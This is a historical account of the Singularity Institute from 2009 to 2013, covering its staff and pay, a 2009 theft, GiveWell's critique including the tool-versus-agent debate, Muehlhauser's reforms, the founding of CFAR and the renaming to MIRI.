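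Goertzel returned to the subject in a 2025 essay responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, Clark (2025) shared the essay on a mailing list on 1 October and agreed with most of it. Goertzel wrote that his conclusion was largely the same as in 2010, but that he now had a better answer to the premise about random minds. He accepted that a random mind would probably not care about people, but argued that nobody would build an AGI by picking a mind at random. Developers would start from some version of human values and give the AGI the purpose of serving at least some people. This is a good objection to the premise as Goertzel had worded it, but it does not answer the Less Wrong reader who had said that the hard part was getting those values into the machine.

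### The researchers and their pay

SIAI's other research was mostly theory, forecasting and ethics. Anna Salamon had worked there since 2008, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. In 2009 she spoke on forecasting AI at the Santa Fe Institute and gave two talks at the Summit. Carl Shulman presented three papers at philosophy and computing conferences that year, one on arms control and intelligence explosions, and two on machine ethics, written with Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton. Salamon, Rayhawk, McCabe, Nelson and Michael Anissimov wrote a paper on using probability distributions instead of stories to think about the future of AI. Peter de Blanc wrote a mathematical paper on expected utility while a visiting fellow, and later became a research fellow.

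By February 2011, one of SIAI's main theoretical questions was how to build a machine that could keep rewriting its own code without changing its overall goal. SIAI also wanted to publish more in academic journals, partly for prestige. Its staff admitted to Karnofsky that they had few impressive achievements so far, and blamed this partly on frequent changes of direction. Karnofsky was not convinced that SIAI had the right team.

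His notes are the best record of what everyone did and earned at the time:

| Person | Work in February 2011 | Approximate pay |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | writing two books on rationality | $80,000 a year |
| Michael Vassar | planning the Persistent Problems Group | $60,000 a year |
| Amy Willey | chief operating officer | $50,000 a year |
| Anna Salamon | bringing SIAI's ideas to academics | $36,000 a year |
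| Carl Shulman | the same, with Salamon | not given |
| Peter de Blanc | a paper and demonstration for an AGI conference at Google | $1,500 a month, with room and board |
| Steve Rayhawk | a demonstration for the same conference | $1,500 a month, with room and board |
| Jasen Murray | running the fellows programme | $1,500 a month, with room and board |

These figures are rough estimates from a conversation. Karnofsky and SIAI agreed to publish them as such, and did not correct them all afterwards. According to one sentence in the notes, all the visiting fellows received $1,500 a month, but according to another, most received only room and board.

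The tax return for 2009 shows $95,000 in pay for Yudkowsky, but he told Reinhart that the payroll company had put his first month's pay for 2010 into 2009 by mistake. If the figure covers thirteen equal months, his salary was about $88,000 a year, somewhat more than the estimate in the interview.

The four annual salaries add up to $226,000. The fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year. Together they made up roughly four-fifths of SIAI's total expenses, which the staff put at around $500,000.

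### The theft and Amy Willey's promotion

Willey came to SIAI as an intern in September 2009 and was its chief operating officer seven months later. In November she discovered that someone had been stealing from the institute. SIAI reported a loss of $118,803 for 2009, nearly a fifth of the $631,794 it took in that year.

Accounts differ on who was responsible for the theft. SIAI blamed "a contractor" in its tax return for 2009, while Timelines also has an entry attributing the theft to two former employees. The return is a formal statement from close to the event, but SIAI may have learned more after filing it. SIAI was still trying to recover the money in 2011.

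In December 2009 SIAI made Willey its chief compliance officer, partly because she had uncovered the theft. It promoted her to chief operating officer in April 2010, and she also took charge of the Summits. Willey gave these dates to Timelines in 2022. The order of events is probably right, but dates recalled after twelve years could be off by a month or so.

### The Visiting Fellows

Vassar had promised to recruit researchers, and SIAI found many of them through Less Wrong, which Yudkowsky started in February 2009. That year SIAI posted a notice on the site, *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, inviting readers to spend the summer working on its projects in the San Francisco Bay Area, with some chance of staying on. Fifteen people came, and they lived and worked in a big house in Santa Clara.

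In December, Salamon (2009) announced in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* that SIAI would now take people throughout the year. According to *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), visitors stayed from one week to three months, and SIAI paid for their flights, room and board. Applicants emailed Salamon a résumé and some information about themselves, and the notice encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure. Fellows in summer 2010 also helped at the Summit.

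The programme produced some research, including de Blanc's paper. By early 2011, under Murray, the fellows were trying to model friendliness and formalise updateless decision theory, a theory of decision-making. They were also studying the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of alien civilisations. But SIAI valued the programme mainly as a way to get to know interesting people, and told Karnofsky that it had almost paid for itself in donations.

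Murray told Karnofsky that the programme in its current form would end in March 2011. SIAI replaced it that summer with a ten-week course, which it announced in *Rationality Boot Camp*. Participants would practise mental skills such as betting at the right odds and learning from what other people know. They would also meditate, and build social courage by making requests they knew others would refuse.

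For people who could not spare the whole summer, SIAI held a one-week camp from 28 May to 4 June. It funded the camp because it wanted more "rational, effective people" who could do research on AI risk or fund it, according to *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk*. The visiting fellows had worked on SIAI's own questions, but the camps taught general skills and left the research for later. Muehlhauser, who had arrived as an intern in April, taught social skills at both camps.

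## Luke Muehlhauser and the change of name, 2011–2013

Luke Muehlhauser came to SIAI in April 2011 as an unpaid intern, and by the end of November he was its executive director. He had studied psychology at university but preferred to teach himself, and had a blog and a podcast on which he interviewed philosophers. SIAI noticed him on Less Wrong, where readers' votes quickly earned him more than 10,000 points. In his video answers to readers' questions, Muehlhauser recalled that he hadn't thought he was special enough to apply even for unpaid work. Louie Helm, a former visiting fellow, called him on Skype and persuaded him to apply.

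Muehlhauser told Michael Anissimov, in a September 2011 interview for MIRI's website, that SIAI hired only people who had already done a lot of volunteer work. Muehlhauser had organised the one-week rationality camp with Anna Salamon, written dozens of articles and led the work on SIAI's first strategic plan. On 1 September the board hired him as a research fellow and Helm as director of development. Helm raised money and built a database of donors. He also started a programme for outside research associates, coordinated the volunteers and helped with the Summit.

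Carl Shulman joined the paid research staff at about the same time. He had written his earlier papers for SIAI as a volunteer, which probably explains why GiveWell's notes from February list no salary for him. Jasen Murray, who had run the fellows programme, resigned at the end of the summer to go into business. SIAI now had eight full-time staff, who cost it $368,000 a year.

By November Michael Vassar was starting his medical company. He kept the title of president but took no salary, and the board chose Muehlhauser to run SIAI. Muehlhauser had been on the payroll for less than three months and had never managed an organisation. He later wrote that he had solved almost every problem by reading what experts advised, asking people who had solved it before, and doing what they said. He recalled that when he telephoned SIAI's advisors, most of them told him, "Nobody from SingInst has ever asked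 me for advice before!"

### The strategic plan

SIAI released its strategic plan on 26 August 2011, six days before it hired Muehlhauser. He had worked on the plan with everyone in the organisation. *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), the announcement on Less Wrong, gave him and Helm most of the credit. Vassar signed the foreword, and the board ratified the plan.

In its *Strategic Plan* (2011), SIAI committed to solving open problems in Friendly AI theory, attracting people and money, and running itself better. The plans for research were fairly general. SIAI would define the problems, look for talented mathematicians and programmers, and estimate the current risk from AI. If donations stayed level, Yudkowsky would finish his books on rationality and return to Friendly AI. If they grew by $500,000, SIAI would hire two more full-time researchers and run a summer programme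 for students who had done well in mathematics and computing competitions.

The management reforms were much more specific. SIAI would publish its tax returns and audited accounts, and adopt policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowers, records and officers' pay. It would have five independent directors and list the board on its website. Staff would keep work logs for the board to read. SIAI also wanted lines of credit, because it sometimes ran short of cash for salaries and event spaces. Most of these are ordinary practices for a charity, and SIAI took several from the guidelines of Charity Navigator, which rates American nonprofits.

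SIAI also planned to hand its rationality training to a new organisation. One reader asked why it wasn't giving up the Summit as well, and was told that it might at some point, but that the training was a higher priority. Another reader had decided not to donate again that summer after reading GiveWell's "disappointing interviews" with SIAI, but changed their mind because of the plan and gave another $500.

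### GiveWell's doubts

In the February 2011 interview, Karnofsky accepted that an unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence, but he had little sense of whether SIAI had the right people to prevent it. If its people had rare insight, he expected them to have turned it into something impressive, such as patents, important publications or successful products. He suggested that they develop speech recognition or translation software. The staff mentioned a new donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of SIAI's ideas and had found none.

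Karnofsky corresponded with Tallinn that May and June, according to Timelines, but Tallinn did not persuade him. On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky published an essay on Less Wrong explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend SIAI. He advised donors who cared about the risk of human extinction to put their money in a fund reserved for that cause, because he thought withholding money from SIAI would advance its mission more than donating to it would.

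In the part of the essay about AI, Karnofsky argued that SIAI had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Google Maps is a tool because it scores the possible routes and shows the best one, but leaves the user to decide whether to take it. An agent would work out the best action and carry it out. Karnofsky thought that an AGI could work as a tool, that this would be much safer, and that SIAI was increasing the danger by encouraging people to build agents. He put the chance of disaster from a Friendly agent at over 90 per cent, even if 100 highly qualified people had checked its design. He admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure.

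The rest was about SIAI itself. A Less Wrong post, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, reprinted these criticisms for separate discussion. Karnofsky wrote that he had a negative impression of SIAI's general competence, but made an exception for its new leaders. He thought Muehlhauser and Helm were more interested in transparency and in testing their own judgement, though they were too new for him to judge by results.

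### What Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky conceded

Muehlhauser had read a draft and told Karnofsky that his complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or ones that SIAI had not answered clearly in writing. Karnofsky counted this in SIAI's favour.

In the comments on the 2012 essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser disagreed about what had gone wrong. Yudkowsky wrote that the recent improvements would have been impossible without more money than SIAI had received in earlier years. Muehlhauser answered that many of them had cost very little, less than SIAI had spent on Ben Goertzel's AGI research or on apartments for visiting fellows. Yudkowsky replied that he had not meant to blame everything on a lack of money, and wrote, "I didn't have the ability to run this organization, and knew this". He added that the people he had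 hoped would run it had not succeeded either, and that the money had kept SIAI going until it found Muehlhauser. He did not name these people, but Tyler Emerson and Vassar are the obvious candidates.

A reader who had worked with Wikimedia's charities said that small nonprofits often take years to adopt methods that seem obvious afterwards. Another worried that if SIAI had ignored the basic books on running a nonprofit, it might also have ignored the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Poor management did not show that SIAI was wrong about AI, but the worry was reasonable for donors who could not judge the technical arguments themselves.

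Muehlhauser published a full response, *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), on 10 July. His discussion of tools and agents relied mainly on a separate reply by Yudkowsky, who argued that a planning tool would pose many of the same problems as an agent, because its designers would still have to understand what its mathematics would lead to in the real world. SIAI wanted to train experts in that. Muehlhauser added that agents would be more powerful, so even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh might build an agent. He agreed that a tool might help with research on Friendly AI, but said researchers would first have to find a safe way to use it.

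He took the criticisms of SIAI one by one:

| Karnofsky's criticism | Muehlhauser's answer | Result by the end of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| SIAI had not made its case clearly. | He agreed, and said that clear writing took more money and researchers than SIAI had. | SIAI published more papers, but the main objections were still in dispute. |
| Few impressive people endorsed its views, and even Thiel and Kurzweil seemed to disagree with them. | He agreed, and said SIAI had not tried very hard to get endorsements. | SIAI had put three on its donation page. |
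| It avoided hard tests of its ability, such as developing a commercial product. | Products would distract it from its mission, and nobody can quickly test a forecast about the next 30 years. | In dispute. |
| Its people believed they were unusually rational, without good evidence. | They had often overestimated themselves, but success in life is only weak evidence of rationality. | In dispute. |
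| It spent most of its time on things other than AI or Friendly AI theory. | It first had to build a community that could supply money and researchers. | SIAI had given up both the rationality training and the Summit. |
| The theft of 2009 showed bad hiring or poor controls. | SIAI had fewer bank accounts, and its treasurer and at least three staff members checked them. | Mostly answered, but SIAI still needed a bookkeeper before it could have an audit. |

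Karnofsky had also complained that SIAI had never properly explained the theft. Muehlhauser wrote that two former employees had taken the money. Earlier in 2012 SIAI had won stipulated judgments (court orders whose terms both sides have agreed on) against them. They had to repay everything, but SIAI had recovered only several thousand dollars by then. Muehlhauser was writing after the case had ended, so his account is probably more reliable than the tax return for 2009, which blames a contractor.

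Muehlhauser also mentions in the reply that Tomer Kagan, a donor who had come to SIAI through the Summit, was a director in July 2012. Kagan is not on the 2008 or 2014 board lists.

Karnofsky answered both replies in the comments. He still did not accept that AI was the most important risk to humanity's survival, or that being the best of the few groups working on it was enough to make SIAI a good use of donors' money.

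### How many of the reforms happened

Six days after his reply, Muehlhauser reviewed the strategic plan goal by goal in *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (2012). SIAI had adopted most of the policies, listed its directors, secured credit and started the work logs. It had added about half a dozen research associates and nearly a dozen remote researchers, and it had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all earlier years combined.

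SIAI had dropped the idea of five independent directors. Muehlhauser had heard too many "nightmare stories" about large boards and thought a smaller one would be more efficient. A smaller board may be more efficient, but independent directors are also a check on the people who run a charity, and SIAI had recently lost a lot of money to theft. It had also done little to estimate the risk from AI. Yudkowsky's rationality books were on hold, and SIAI had retained a bestselling science author to work on them instead. Yudkowsky was due to start a series of posts in late August on open problems in Friendly AI, but in late September a reader asked whether it was still coming.

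Muehlhauser was assessing his own work, but he was fairly critical of it. He wrote that SIAI was "in pretty bad shape" when he and Helm arrived, that several problems remained, and that it had made less progress than he had hoped. Donors did not find reform exciting, and one had failed to pay a $46,000 pledge.

### The Center for Applied Rationality

Muehlhauser thought SIAI was behind largely because it had put so much work into the new organisation for rationality training. Many of SIAI's donors and recruits had come to it through an interest in rationality, but outsiders found it confusing that one institute worked on both human reasoning and advanced AI. Separate organisations would let people support either cause without the other. Another reason for the new organisation was that SIAI's own people needed to become more rational, as Muehlhauser had argued in internal discussions.

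The staff at first called the project "Rationality Org". SIAI announced the project's permanent name, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), in a progress report on 8 May 2012. By July CFAR had charitable status and a website, and was running retreats. But SIAI's fundraising notice that month, *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012), still listed the separation as a plan for the coming year, and donors could give to CFAR through SIAI. In December SIAI called CFAR "now-separate" and said CFAR would run its own fundraiser.

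Salamon left SIAI's research staff to become CFAR's executive director. She probably moved gradually, since she had helped run the rationality camps in 2011 and was still building a simple model of AI risk for SIAI in July 2012. Yudkowsky also helped set up CFAR, and planned to return to AI full-time once it was running.

### The new name and the turn to mathematics

SIAI had agreed to change its name when it sold the Summit to Singularity University. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the announcement, MIRI (2013) said its market research had found that researchers could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". They also warned that its work might change, so its name should be general, like a university department's. MIRI liked that the new name was easy to spell and suggested technical research. It could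 not get the web address miri.org, so it chose intelligence.org.

SIAI had begun turning to mathematics before it changed its name. From 11 to 17 November 2012, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and Mihály Barasz spent a week in Berkeley working on one mathematical problem related to Friendly AI. SIAI mainly wanted to find out how large such a team should be and whether the problem was manageable. The four thought they had produced enough for one to three papers. Christiano was still developing the result almost a year later, according to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013).

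The new website opened on 28 February, with research and research advisors prominent on the home page, according to MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013). On 13 April Muehlhauser confirmed that MIRI would put less effort into public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. MIRI held three more workshops between April and September.

MIRI said its mission had not changed, but it rewrote the statement of purpose in its tax return for 2013. Most of the new statement was about research, raising awareness and giving advice. MIRI also reserved the right to build a superhuman AI itself, "as necessary", which made SIAI's original goal a last resort.

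### The staff before and after

The change of direction also led to staff changes. Amy Willey had left around the end of 2012 and Anissimov in January 2013. On 18 April MIRI announced that its executive assistant, Ioven Fables, was leaving too, because a research organisation had different operational needs.

| Person | End of 2011 | Early 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Luke Muehlhauser | executive director | executive director |
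| Louie Helm | director of development | still on the staff |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | research fellow | research fellow |
| Carl Shulman | research fellow | probably still a researcher, as he was in December 2012 |
| Anna Salamon | research fellow | leading CFAR |
| Michael Vassar | president, unpaid | gone |
| Amy Willey | chief operating officer | gone |
| Michael Anissimov | media director | gone from January |
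| Ioven Fables | not recorded | executive assistant until April |

Half of the eight people there at the end of 2011 had gone by February 2013. Most who left had worked on the Summit, publicity or management, but MIRI also had fewer research fellows just as it was turning to research. It had four in September 2011, and Muehlhauser's promotion and Salamon's move left only Yudkowsky and Shulman, unless MIRI had hired others. The remote researchers and associates made up some of the difference, and MIRI used its workshops to meet people it might hire.

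One of those people, Nate Soares, replaced Muehlhauser as executive director in 2015, as *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares* announced. Soares had attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, while he was working at Google, and MIRI offered him a job soon afterwards. Muehlhauser went to work for GiveWell and later led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. Yudkowsky stayed at MIRI and became chair of its board in 2023.
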